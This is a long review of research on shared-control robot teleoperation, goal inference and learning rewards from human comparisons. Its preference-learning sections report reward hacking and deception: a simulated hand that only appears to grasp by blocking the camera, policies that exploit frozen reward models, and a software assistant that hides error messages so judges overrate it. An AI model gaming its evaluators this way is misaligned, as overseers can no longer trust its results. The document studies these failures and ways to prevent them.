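Seventeen people also tried the landing task. With assistance, their success rate rose from 2 to 32 per cent, and they rated the controls as more responsive and trustworthy. But a simulated pilot that gave no input succeeded 27 per cent of the time with similar help, so much of the improvement may not have depended on people's commands. A second test, with 14 people and a real arm, is more convincing because they had to put a disk on one of two posts, and the system could not succeed by ignoring their commands. Assistance raised their success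 rate from 89 to 100 per cent and cut the average attempt from 209 steps to 144.

The method needs neither a reward function nor a model of how people behave, but it assumes that the expert attempts include whatever the operator wants to do. If every expert put the bread in the toaster, the gripper would drift back towards the slot when an operator tried to set the bread down on a plate.

### Learning to correct

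A residual copilot reverses the roles in *HiL-ResRL*. The operator's command passes through in full, and a trained policy adds a small correction:

executed action = operator's command + scale × learned correction.

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this for assembly tasks with less than a millimetre of clearance, such as fitting a gear onto a shaft. People know where the gear should go but cannot align it that precisely through the interface. The scale limits how far the copilot can depart from the command.

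The copilot learns in simulation by reinforcement learning, which takes far too many attempts to do with a real person. Sha and colleagues therefore replace the person with a stand-in built from less than five minutes of real teleoperation. The stand-in finds recorded commands close to the current one and replays a short stretch from one of them, with occasional disturbances. The recordings can include failures, so the stand-in makes human mistakes for the copilot to correct.

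Twelve novices then used the copilot on a real robot arm to fit gears and pegs, and four experienced operators used it to thread nuts. Success rates rose on all three tasks, by up to 30 per cent for the nuts, and people generally reported a lower workload. The assisted attempts were also better training data. A policy trained on successful assisted demonstrations of the gear task inserted the gear in 9 of 20 trials, while a policy trained on the same number of successful demonstrations from ordinary teleoperation never did. The assisted movements were more consistent and contained fewer abrupt recoveries, which makes them easier to imitate.

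The method assumes that people behave the same way with the copilot as without it. Sha and colleagues note that this may be wrong, because people adapt. An operator who learns that the copilot will align the gear may stop trying to align it, and the copilot has never trained with such an operator. The copilot also needs a simulation of the task and a reward for completing it. The method therefore suits an operator who can state the goal but not carry out the movements, and is little use to one who is still working out what they want.

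Sha and colleagues' simulations also show a weakness in diffusion-based help. A simulated expert got 61 per cent of the way through the nut-threading task alone, but only 28 per cent when paired with a diffusion copilot trained on the same expert data. Combining two sources of good actions can disrupt the steady rotation and carefully controlled contact that threading needs.

Any kind of help can hinder a very good operator, so a system that assists everyone equally will hold some people back. The residual copilot lowered a simulated expert's progress on peg insertion from 99 to 93 per cent, and diffusion lowered an expert's success rate in block pushing from 99 to 95 per cent. Equal blending had a similar effect on the SAPS expert who closed the drawer.

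### Coarse hand motions and learned skills

Robot hands are a harder case because most people cannot turn an object in one by teleoperation. The operator cannot feel the contacts, and one badly placed finger can make the hand drop the object. *DexterityGen* (Yin, Wang et al., 2025) uses learned skills to control the fingers and treats the operator's hand movements only as a rough guide.

They first used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach a four-fingered hand with 16 joints to move objects from one grasp to another. This produced 10 billion recorded steps, equivalent to almost 32 years of experience. A diffusion model then learned which finger movements tend to work in each situation. When a person in a motion-capture glove moves their fingers, the system picks a movement with a probability proportional to

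(how likely the movement is under the learned skills) × exp(−its distance from the command).

This has the same form as the scores in Trautman's model. The first factor favours movements that keep hold of the object, and the second favours movements close to what the operator asked for. If the second factor is too weak, the hand holds the object safely but does not turn it as the operator wants, because the skills contain no goal. If it is too strong, the hand repeats the operator's mistakes.

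Two people compared DexterityGen with ordinary teleoperation after practising with each for 30 minutes. In four tasks of turning an object to a given position, they failed all 20 attempts at each task with ordinary teleoperation, dropping the object almost immediately. With DexterityGen they succeeded in 9 to 13 of 20 attempts. This is a clear example of people steering a behaviour they could not produce themselves, although a test with two users is too small to establish how widely it would work. Using tools was still difficult. The users turned a screwdriver to the right position in 16 of 20 attempts but got as far as tightening a bolt in only three.

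The system is designed for an operator who wants to keep hold of the object. If the operator lifts a supporting finger or opens the whole hand, the system overrides the movement and keeps the robot's fingers in place. This prevents many accidents, but the system cannot distinguish a slip from a decision to let go, so the researchers switched the assistance off to release an object.

*Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) uses recordings of human hands handling objects to guide the controller's training, so that its skills resemble what operators do naturally. Wan, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *DexFLEX*, instead add a sense of touch. Their system generates several candidate movements, some based on the operator's command and some that ignore it. It predicts how each would change the contacts between fingers and object, then picks one that follows the command without losing the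 grip.

Two operators tried this on six real tasks, including hammering and flipping toast with a spatula. The average success rate was 29.2 per cent with ordinary teleoperation, 52.5 per cent with the DexterityGen method and 78.3 per cent with DexFLEX. Without touch sensors, DexFLEX's success rate fell to 59.2 per cent. DexFLEX made little change to the operator's commands when they were simply moving an object, and intervened mostly around impacts, releases and changes of grip.

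A simulated test suggests that the movement closest to a command is not always closest to what the operator intended. Wan and colleagues corrupted an expert's commands with noise, delays and wrongly lifted fingers, then measured how far the executed movements were from the original commands. The error was 0.45 when the system chose the candidate closest to the corrupted command, and 0.18 when it also considered the predicted contacts. This approach depends on the operator wanting something the system has learned to do, and Wan and colleagues report that it can still fail when a command falls outside the movements in its training.

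## How does a system infer what the operator intends, and what if it is wrong?

To give most kinds of help with a movement, a system has to guess what the movement is for. People often cannot say exactly where on a crowded table they want to put a cup, or how large a bite of food they want, so shared-control systems usually infer the goal from the commands the operator is already giving rather than asking.

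### Guessing a goal from a joystick

Suppose two cups stand on a table, and the system starts with even odds on which one the operator wants. The operator pushes the joystick three times, and each push is twice as likely if the goal is the left cup as if it is the right. Bayes' rule combines the starting odds with this evidence:

P(goal | inputs) = P(inputs | goal) × P(goal) / Σ P(inputs | goal′) × P(goal′),

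where the sum runs over every goal the system considers. Each push doubles the odds on the left cup, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. Its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and finally 8/9.

The "twice as likely" figure has to come from a model of how people steer, usually the exponential choice model that also underlies reward inference. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much each push would add to the cost of reaching each goal, where cost is roughly travel time. The more a push adds, the less likely a person heading for that goal is to make it. If a push adds 0.69 units more on the way to the right cup than on the way to the left, a person who wants the left cup is twice as likely to make it as one who wants the right, because e^0.69 is about 2.

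The system has to infer the operator's goal from the operator's commands, not from the robot's movements. If it moved the gripper left and then counted that movement as evidence, its own help would raise the probability it assigns to whichever goal it already rated most likely.

### Helping before the guess is certain

Many systems predict first and act afterwards, giving no help until one goal is clearly the most likely. On a crowded table, that may not happen until the gripper has almost arrived. Javdani and colleagues' method, hindsight optimisation, starts helping immediately by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost:

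expected cost = Σ P(goal) × (cost of the action + lowest remaining cost to that goal).

The calculation assumes that the true goal will become known straight after the action, which makes it simple enough to repeat 50 times a second.

Suppose the cups are 40 centimetres ahead of the gripper, one 30 centimetres to the left and the other 30 centimetres to the right, and that cost is proportional to distance. When both cups are equally likely to be the goal, the sideways pulls cancel and the system moves the gripper straight ahead, at 80 per cent of the strength it would use if it knew the goal. When the left cup's probability reaches 8/9, the system also pulls the gripper left, at 47 per cent of that full strength. If the gripper were directly between two equally likely cups, the system would give no help, because no movement would bring the gripper closer to both.

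The drawback is that the system never acts to learn more about the operator's intent, for example by moving to a place where the operator's next push would reveal more. Javdani and colleagues accept this because the operator keeps supplying information anyway and because people find constant questions frustrating.

The first study compared hindsight optimisation with a predict-then-act system that blends commands. Ten people with experience in robotics used both to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. Hindsight optimisation was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick movement (p = 0.021), but participants felt less in control (p = 0.007). On a preference scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), the average was 2.9, but this preference for blending was not statistically significant. One participant admitted to being faster with hindsight optimisation but disliked "feeling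 it has a mind of its own".

The other study used a harder task. Twenty-two people used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions at a time, so they had to switch between three modes to move and turn the fork. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, the predict-then-act system, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

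Hindsight optimisation had a higher success rate than direct teleoperation (p = 0.021) and the predict-then-act system (p = 0.0498). It was also faster than both and required less joystick movement. With it, eight participants never had to switch modes. The predict-then-act system was no faster than direct teleoperation. It took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and helped only 31 per cent of the time. By then participants had already turned the fork to point downwards, which was the hardest part and was the same for all three bites.

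This time participants ranked hindsight optimisation above the predict-then-act system (p = 0.006), although they again felt less in control. Full autonomy was the fastest method. On average, participants ranked it below direct teleoperation, but the difference was not statistically significant. One participant complained that full autonomy "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

The study also revealed a problem with persistent help. The robot's estimate of the food's location could be slightly off, and when participants tried to correct the fork's position, the system kept moving it back.

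### When the goal is not on the list

The same thing happens on a larger scale when the operator wants something the system has not considered. Suppose a sugar bowl stands to the left of the two cups, but the system's list includes only the cups. The operator pushes towards the bowl. Each push has a probability of 2 per cent if the goal is the left cup and 1 per cent if it is the right cup. Neither goal explains the pushes well, but Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so after three pushes the left cup again has a probability of 8/9. If the list had included the bowl, with equal starting odds for all three goals and a 50 per cent probability of each push if the bowl was the goal, the bowl's probability would now be above 99.9 per cent.

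As the system becomes more certain that the operator wants the left cup, it takes more control and pulls the gripper away from the bowl. The operator pushes harder, but no goal on the system's list explains why. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) shows this on a real arm. The system's list contained a notepad and a roll of tape, but the operator wanted to open a drawer next to the notepad. The system inferred that the notepad was the goal, and the arm got stuck because its commands conflicted with the operator's.

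Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), address this by judging each goal on its own as well as against the others. Their method, CASA, estimates the rationality coefficient *β* separately for each goal:

*β* = (steps so far × directions of control) / (2 × wasted cost).

The wasted cost is how far the route's cost has risen above that of the best route to that goal. A high *β* means the operator is steering efficiently towards the goal, and a low *β* means the goal explains their commands badly. The operator's share of control is 1/*β* for the most likely goal, capped at 1.

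Suppose the operator has steered in three directions for ten steps, so the numerator of *β* is 30. If they have wasted 3 units on the way to the left cup, *β* is 5, and the system takes 80 per cent of the control. If they are heading for the sugar bowl and have wasted 20 units relative to the left cup and 40 relative to the right, *β* is 0.75 for the left cup and 0.375 for the right. The left cup still explains their steering better than the right, but the operator gets full control. When every *β* is below a threshold, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns a cost function for the new task and adds it to the list.

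Zurek and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm. When the goal was on the list, CASA did about as well as ordinary blending. When it was missing, CASA soon gave control back, while ordinary blending made people work against the robot. Once CASA had learned the new task, its help improved significantly. The simulation left out much of the difficulty of operating a real arm. This matters because *β* cannot distinguish an unlisted goal from a clumsy attempt at a listed one. An operator with a tremor may make so many stray movements that the system withdraws help they need.

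### Learning the list from daily use

Jonnavittula and colleagues reason that a system could learn tasks from repetition instead of starting with a list of tasks, since someone with a wheelchair-mounted arm opens the same fridge every day. Their system, SARI, has three trained parts. The first uses the operator's commands so far to guess the task. The second predicts the operator's next action from what they did in similar situations. The third estimates whether the current attempt resembles any past one and, if it does not, reduces the robot's share of control. They trained this third part using distorted versions of past attempts as examples of unfamiliar behaviour.

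Ten people without disabilities each taught the system to reach for a cup and open a drawer. Nobody told the robot which task they were doing. After six repetitions, opening the drawer took them significantly less effort with the system's help than without it. The system could still help with earlier tasks about as well as versions trained on one task alone.

Another ten people compared SARI with CASA on a real robot arm. The tasks were dropping a lemon into a pan, pouring soup and stirring. When participants first tried pouring or stirring, before the system had learned these tasks, CASA kept nearly the maximum share of control the researchers allowed, and the tasks took longer than without assistance. SARI gave control back to the participants. Nine of the ten preferred SARI.

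CASA did worse here than its developers found, probably in part because all three tasks involve picking something up and moving it over the pan, so much of the movement in an unfamiliar task also fits a familiar one. The comparison also comes from SARI's developers, and experts supplied the demonstrations for both systems. But it shows that an unlisted goal is hard to detect when the movement toward it begins like the movement toward a listed one.

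Learning from repetition also has limits. In tests with a simulated operator, SARI stayed accurate as the number of goals rose to 20, but it performed worse as the number of skills it learned rose to eight. Different skills, such as pushing a bowl and stabbing a piece of fruit, can involve similar situations. SARI also cannot help with a task the first time, but in a simulation reported in Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, operators spent no more effort on a new task than they would have without the system.

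### Using common sense to widen the list

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can suggest goals that nobody has listed or demonstrated. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *CASPER*, use one to help people operate a mobile robot with two arms. While the operator drives, the system works in the background:

1. The model looks at the camera image and lists plausible combinations of a skill and an object, such as "pour into the pan".
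2. It picks the most likely combination from a recent stretch of the operator's movements, with arrows drawn on the image to show how the gripper has moved.
3. The system runs this several times in parallel and stays silent unless enough of the answers agree.
4. It announces its guess aloud, and the operator accepts or rejects it with a key.
5. If the operator accepts, the robot carries out the skill and then returns control.

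Common sense helps a system infer the operator's intent when the gripper's distance from objects is misleading. In one test, the gripper carried a jar of pasta close to a box of sweetener. Methods based on movement alone predicted that the operator wanted to pour the pasta into the box, while Casper predicted the pan.

Thirteen able-bodied people used the robot for three household tasks of two to five steps. Two of the comparison systems also helped, but one guessed the intended object from its distance and the other used Bayes' rule.

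| | Teleoperation | Distance | Bayes' rule | Casper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 76% | 40% | 45% | 89% |
| Average time | 256 s | 248 s | 253 s | 219 s |

Casper's success rate was significantly higher than the other systems', and people reported a lower workload than with teleoperation on every NASA-TLX scale except performance. The other two assistance systems used Casper's predictions of the skill and had to guess only the object, yet people succeeded far less often with them than with no help. Help based on a wrong guess can therefore be much worse than none.

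Casper's list of possible intentions is longer than its predecessors', but it includes only skills in the robot's library. Each intention must also be a skill plus an object, so the system cannot represent a wish to carry the pasta slowly or to take it round the back of the laptop. Because Casper relies on common sense, it may also misread an operator who wants something unusual. The confirmation step protects the operator from unwanted actions, but they then have to steer the robot through the task themselves.

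### Operators adapt too

Javdani and colleagues assume that people have a fixed goal and steer as if the robot were not helping. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested whether people do steer that way. Twenty-four people played a game in which they steered a ball into moving bubbles. When the player's input and the system's were blended equally, many players stopped aiming precisely and pushed towards clusters of bubbles, leaving the details to the system. In another version, the system made every movement and used the players' key presses only to guess which bubble they wanted. Ten players described pressing keys more or less at random in this version, and the system would still have treated those presses as evidence about their goal.

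Aronson and Short then set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited 30 people to pick up cups of sweets. The assistance pulled the gripper towards three false goals, none of which was a cup. People succeeded in 42 of their first 120 attempts when the system blended their commands equally with the assistance, and everyone succeeded at least once by the end of the study. They learned to find positions where the pulls balanced and lower the gripper from there. They did slightly better in later attempts (p < 0.03).

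Operators can sometimes overcome a wrong guess, but the success rate was only 35 per cent. When the researchers halved the robot's speed and gave the operator 80 per cent of the control, the people who had struggled most succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The study also shows why fixed models of the user are risky. Some participants first moved the stick just to see how the arm responded, and a system that treats every push as a step towards a goal will misread these movements.

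*Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy*, by Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa, points out a related problem that also affects the residual copilot. Researchers usually build user models from data collected without assistance, but people behave differently when they have it.

One way to make this adaptation useful is to show people what the system has guessed. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, displayed the probability of each goal on a screen. People gave less input when they could see the guess, letting go when it was right and stepping in when it was wrong. The researchers then changed the system's model of the operator to match:

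cost of an input = change in distance to the goal + displayed probability of the goal × size of the input.

Suppose the screen shows 80 per cent for the left cup and 20 per cent for the right, and the operator pushes straight ahead, which brings the gripper equally close to both. In the ordinary model, the push gives no information about the goal. In the new model, a push of size 1 carries a penalty of 0.8 if the operator wants the left cup and 0.2 if they want the right. The penalty is larger for the left cup because operators who want it can see that the robot is already heading there, so they have little reason to push. With *β* = 1, the right cup's probability rises from 20 to 31 per cent. If the operator lets go instead, the system gradually takes more control.

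Twelve people tried this on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a salt shaker and bringing a drink to a mug. They gave significantly less input with the new model and the display than with the ordinary model, with or without the display. They also found the robot easier to control. The sample was small and ten of the twelve had used robots before, but the result suggests that a system should account for what its operator can see.

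Adaptation can also change the goal. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, consider an operator who steers towards one of two bottles when the robot could grasp the other more securely. In their model, the operator's "adaptability" is the probability that they switch to the robot's goal at each step once they recognise it. The robot estimates this probability from how the operator responds. It gets a reward for reaching either goal, a larger one for the better goal, and a penalty for each step of disagreement.

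Suppose the better bottle is worth 10 extra points and each step of disagreement loses 1 point. An operator with an adaptability of 0.5 takes about two steps to switch, so the robot should insist on the better bottle. An operator with an adaptability of 0.05 takes about 20 steps, so the robot should give in. Only the robot's actions move the arm, so without the penalty for disagreement, the robot would do best by ignoring the operator completely.

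In a study with 51 people, this method improved the team's performance compared with always following the operator's preference, and people's trust in the robot remained high. This supports using it when the operator has chosen a bad grasp. But the method assumes that the robot can determine which goal is better. A robot may be able to determine which bottle it can hold safely, but it has no authority to decide whether someone should eat the marshmallow.

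### How much help do people want?

*Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) let people choose how much help they received. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, operated an assistive arm and, between tasks, asked for "more" or "less" help. A researcher translated these requests into three settings: how confident the system had to be before it helped, how confident it had to be before it gave the most help, and how much help that maximum was. Everyone found settings they were happy with, but some kept more control than was best for their performance.

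Other evidence seems to favour assistance. Jonnavittula and colleagues report that, in surveys, disabled adults who use assistive robots preferred shared autonomy to full autonomy or full manual control. But one of the two studies they cite for this is by Gopinath and colleagues. The findings are compatible, because a person can want to share control and still want a larger share than would give the best performance.

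The difficulty of the task also matters. Javdani and colleagues' participants leaned towards the less active system for simple grasping and preferred the more active one for the fork task. The SAPS user with quadriplegia, however, preferred teleoperation. These experiments included too few disabled people to show what most would choose. The case for letting each person adjust the help is stronger, because success rates and completion times don't cover everything people want.

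### When there is no settled goal

All these methods assume that the operator already has a goal in mind, which the system has to infer. Researchers ensured this was true in most of the experiments. Participants in the feeding study named their bite before each attempt, and participants in other studies were told which object to reach. At a real meal, however, someone may start moving the fork before deciding what to eat.

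A system using Bayes' rule can allow for the operator changing their mind. If the left cup has a probability of 8/9 and there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator switches cups before the next push, the probability falls to about 81 per cent. The system then responds more quickly when the pushes change direction. But this assumes that the operator wants one particular cup at every moment. An operator who has not decided has no goal for the system to discover yet, so even odds in that case do not mean that the system lacks information.

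Hindsight optimisation can still help at first, since moving forward keeps both cups within reach. The danger comes when the operator drifts slightly to the left, because the system treats this as evidence for the left cup and starts to pull that way. The operator may then take the left cup because it is now closer, and the prediction will look correct in the record even though the system partly caused the choice. The people who switched bottles for Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot show that a system can influence choices in this way.

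A system can still infer some things about an undecided person, such as which options they have ruled out or which movements they dislike. It should use that to keep the remaining options open and let the operator choose among them, even if one looks more likely. A confirmation step like Casper's also gives people a chance to refuse, though an undecided person may accept a suggestion simply because the system offered it. Some people will not know what they want until they see how the alternatives turn out.

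## When is it enough to compare finished attempts?

Comparing finished attempts lets people choose after they have seen the alternatives. This is enough when the judge can perceive everything that matters about an attempt and bad attempts do little damage.

### From clips to a policy

The standard method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and chatbot developers later adopted it. It has three parts, which run at the same time:

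1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to get higher scores from the reward model, a neural network that estimates how good each moment is.
2. Software picks two clips of one or two seconds from the recordings. A person chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The system refits the reward model to all the answers so far.

A clip's score is the sum of its moments' scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two clips' scores into the probability of each answer. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Every answer therefore has a probability of at least 5 per cent, however low the reward model scores the chosen clip, so a single mistaken answer cannot rule out a good reward function.

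The reward model makes the method practical. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch, so the reward model scores all of it and people judge less than 1 per cent.

### A backflip in 900 comparisons

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg. A person would struggle to demonstrate a backflip by driving the leg's motors, and it is not obvious how to write a reward function for one. But most people can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practiced for about 70 hours in simulation. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

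The researchers judged the backflip themselves, but the method also worked with people who knew nothing about it. On eight standard simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task gave results close to training on the true reward. Contractors judged six of the tasks after reading a description of one or two sentences, and took three to five seconds per answer. Depending on the task, human answers were usually between half as useful and just as useful as answers computed from the true reward. On a four-legged robot they were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

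Judges have to keep making comparisons as the policy improves. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, the policy later reached situations the comparisons did not cover. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally went on for ever. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new policies against them. In three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. When judges kept making comparisons during training, they marked down the odd behaviour once it became common, so such loopholes did not last.

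### The hand in front of the camera

The same method also taught a simulated robot hand to look as if it were grasping an object instead of actually grasping it. The hand moved between the object and the camera, so on the judges' screen it seemed to be holding the object.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. A flat image shows little depth, so a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. If judges prefer a few such clips, the reward model gives high scores to images where the hand covers the object. Moving in front of an object is also much easier to discover by trial and error than grasping it.

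More comparisons from the same camera would probably not have helped. They tend to cancel out random errors, but even a careful judge would have kept making this mistake. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that judges could estimate depth. But someone had to notice the trick first, and a less obvious one might have been missed.

### Rewarding what the judge can see

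Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of the general problem. In their model, the judge sees only part of what happened, forms beliefs about the rest and compares attempts by their apparent value:

apparent value = Σ P(what happened, given what the judge saw) × true value.

A system that assumes the judge sees everything will learn the apparent value and train the policy to maximise it.

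Suppose a camera at the toaster shows only the front of the slice. An intact slice is worth 10 points and a crushed one 0. Careful handling loses 2 points for the time it takes, and turning the slice to show its back loses another point. When the judge sees only an undamaged front, a trusting judge puts the probability that the slice is intact at 90 per cent, and a sceptical judge puts it at 50 per cent.

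| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value, trusting judge | Apparent value, sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle the slice carefully | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Crush it quickly, with the damage at the back | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Handle it carefully and show the back | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With the trusting judge, the system learns to crush the slice and hide the damage. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy scores well by making the judge overestimate how well it did. With the sceptical judge, the system learns to give up a point to prove that the slice is intact, which they call overjustification. Neither judge ranks the best behaviour highest, because a slice crushed at the back looks just as good from the front and arrives sooner.

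The paper proves that if the policy that looks best to the judge is not actually the best, it must show at least one of these two faults when compared with the best policy. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the judge. In the paper's examples, the judge reads only a log, and a software assistant can suppress the error messages from a failed installation or fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation worked.

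A system can do better if it takes into account what the judge sees and believes. In four small simulated tests, the ordinary method never found the best behaviour, while a version with an exact model of the judge's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. Nobody has an exact model of a real judge's beliefs, and some ambiguity would remain even with one. For example, if a successful installation looks the same with and without suppressed error messages, the judge's answers can reveal only an average of the values of the two cases.

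Letting judges see more is simpler. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements based on partial views with a few high-effort ones based on full views, or letting judges question the system about what they cannot see. At the toaster, someone could check the back of every twentieth slice.

The same choice arises when a model judges the attempts. One automatic method compares only the final frame of each attempt, while the general-purpose reward model in *Robometer* (2026) compares whole videos. A final frame of toast on a plate doesn't show whether the robot dropped the toast on the way.

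### What a comparison leaves out

Even a judge who sees everything conveys little with each answer. Suppose two 300-step attempts at the toaster task differ mainly at step 200, where the gripper closed too hard in one of them. The judge's answer shows which attempt was better, but not that step 200 made the difference. Any reward model that gives the better attempt a higher total fits this answer, including one that puts all the credit on the last step.

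In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people compared whole attempts at setting a table. In one recording, the learned reward jumped near the end, although the robot had not just finished any part of the task. Shorter clips narrow down which moment a judgment refers to, but they can leave out context the judge needs. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught the system more per clip but less per frame. In the game Q*bert, the policy they trained on human judgments never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

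Another solution is to label moments within each attempt. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes from 50 to 200 demonstrations. An expert then put each half-second of peeling into one of six thickness categories and gave each peel an overall rating. Further training on these labels improved performance by up to 40 per cent. The labels were one person's ratings rather than comparisons, so they depend on that person using the scale consistently.

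A judge who can only compare attempts also can't explain how to improve them. If both attempts crush the slice, the judge can pick the less crushed one but can't tell the robot to loosen its grip. People sometimes try to give such guidance through their choices anyway. Judges in the study by Ibarz and colleagues seemed to prefer clips that showed the game character exploring in particular directions. This trapped the policy in repetitive behaviour that made no progress, rather than encouraging it to explore.

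People also cannot choose something that the system has never tried. In the games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a player must do many things right before anything good happens. Comparisons alone led to no progress in either game because none of the clips showed the beginnings of success. For navigation, *CHOP* (2026) avoids this problem by asking people to compare possible paths through a recorded scene, including the one the robot took, so they can prefer a route it did not take. This is harder for grasping because a line on a picture can show where a robot would drive but not whether its fingers would hold an object.

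Finally, comparing finished attempts comes too late to prevent harm during them. By the time the judge chooses the better of two attempts, the robot may have dropped the bread in both. Hopper's falls during its 70 hours of practice did no damage because they were simulated. When a real robot works near people, somebody still needs to be able to stop or correct it during the attempt. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) combines human help while a robot works with preference training that improves its vision-language-action model afterwards.

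### Choosing better questions

Active query selection means choosing the comparisons that will give the system the most information. Suppose 100 reward functions are still possible and the judge makes no mistakes. If 95 of them favour attempt A over attempt B, the judge will probably choose A, which rules out only five. A comparison that splits them evenly rules out 50 whatever the answer, and seven such comparisons would be enough to find the right one.

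Selecting which clips people compare mainly reduces the number of answers needed, and it doesn't always do that. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and showed people the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that this method did no better than random choice and went back to choosing clips at random.

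If the system can generate new trajectories for its questions instead of choosing among recordings, selection also helps with behaviour the system has not tried. It could in principle generate pairs that differ at only one moment, which would show which moment accounts for the judge's preference. But the judge still cannot suggest an improvement, and selection does not prevent harm or fix a bad camera angle. If three reward models have all learned to treat a hand in front of an object as a grasp, their predictions agree, so the system does not ask the judge about it.

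### Starting from a demonstration

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduces DemPref, a system that uses a demonstration to work out which reward functions are plausible, then generates pairs of trajectories for a person to compare, chosen to divide those functions as evenly as possible. In three simulated tasks, the system learned as much from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as it did from 20 to 35 comparisons without a demonstration.

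Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a target while keeping low over a table and clear of a block. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because the two combinations had worked about equally well with a simulated teacher. Participants gave the demonstrations by keyboard, and many found the arm hard to control.

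Participants thought the robot did the task better after training with comparisons, and they preferred training it that way (p = 0.02 for both). After five demonstrations, the robot often did not try to reach the target. In several cases, the system had learned to put avoiding collisions above almost everything else, and in one test layout the block was closer to the robot than in training. The simulated teacher had no trouble controlling the arm, so the difference with real people is probably due in large part to poor demonstrations.

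However, participants did not find the comparisons significantly easier (p = 0.30). The system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting. One participant found it hard to work out what the two options were meant to test.

Ibarz and colleagues had already combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine Atari games. The combination beat pure imitation on seven and reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. They also helped the policy make initial progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons alone had failed. A program with access to the game's score made most of the comparisons in these experiments, and human judges did clearly worse than the program in three games.

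### Comparing one quality at a time

Some comparisons are hard because the judge cares about several things at once. In one task that Torne and colleagues studied, a robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it might pick the toast up with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. Judges asked which attempt is better overall will give inconsistent answers.

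The researchers therefore asked people to compare attempts on separate qualities, such as speed, hygiene and damage to the toast, and trained a reward model to score attempts on each quality. They then trained π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the SAPS study, with each attempt's scores written into the instruction, much like the quality labels in π0.7.

The table gives success rates on real robots, with 20 trials for each method on each task.

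| Task | Imitation only | Overall comparisons | Comparisons by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 15% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 33% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 34% | 75% |

This is good evidence that a vision-language-action model can learn from comparisons, and that what people are asked matters as much as how many answers they give. People gave about as many overall judgements as separate ones, except for the shorts, where collecting that many would have taken too long. Yet the overall judgements hardly improved on imitation. The cube task favours the new method, because "in the blue bowl" was one of the qualities. Without that task, the averages are still 73 per cent and 39 per cent.

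Each separate question also took only a little over half as long to answer as an overall comparison, because judges watched each pair of videos once and then answered several questions about it.

People did not have to foresee all the qualities they would judge before training began. For the toast, they made up their own list, using 41 different labels across 295 pairs of videos. With the shorts, they first looked at whether each fold happened at all, then turned to wrinkles and alignment once the robot could fold reliably.

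### Judging by feel

A lower-body exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves its wearer's legs. The wearer can tell which of two walks was more comfortable, but there is no known formula for comfort. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) recorded how much energy wearers used, but energy use did not predict which walks they preferred, since the machine does the work of walking.

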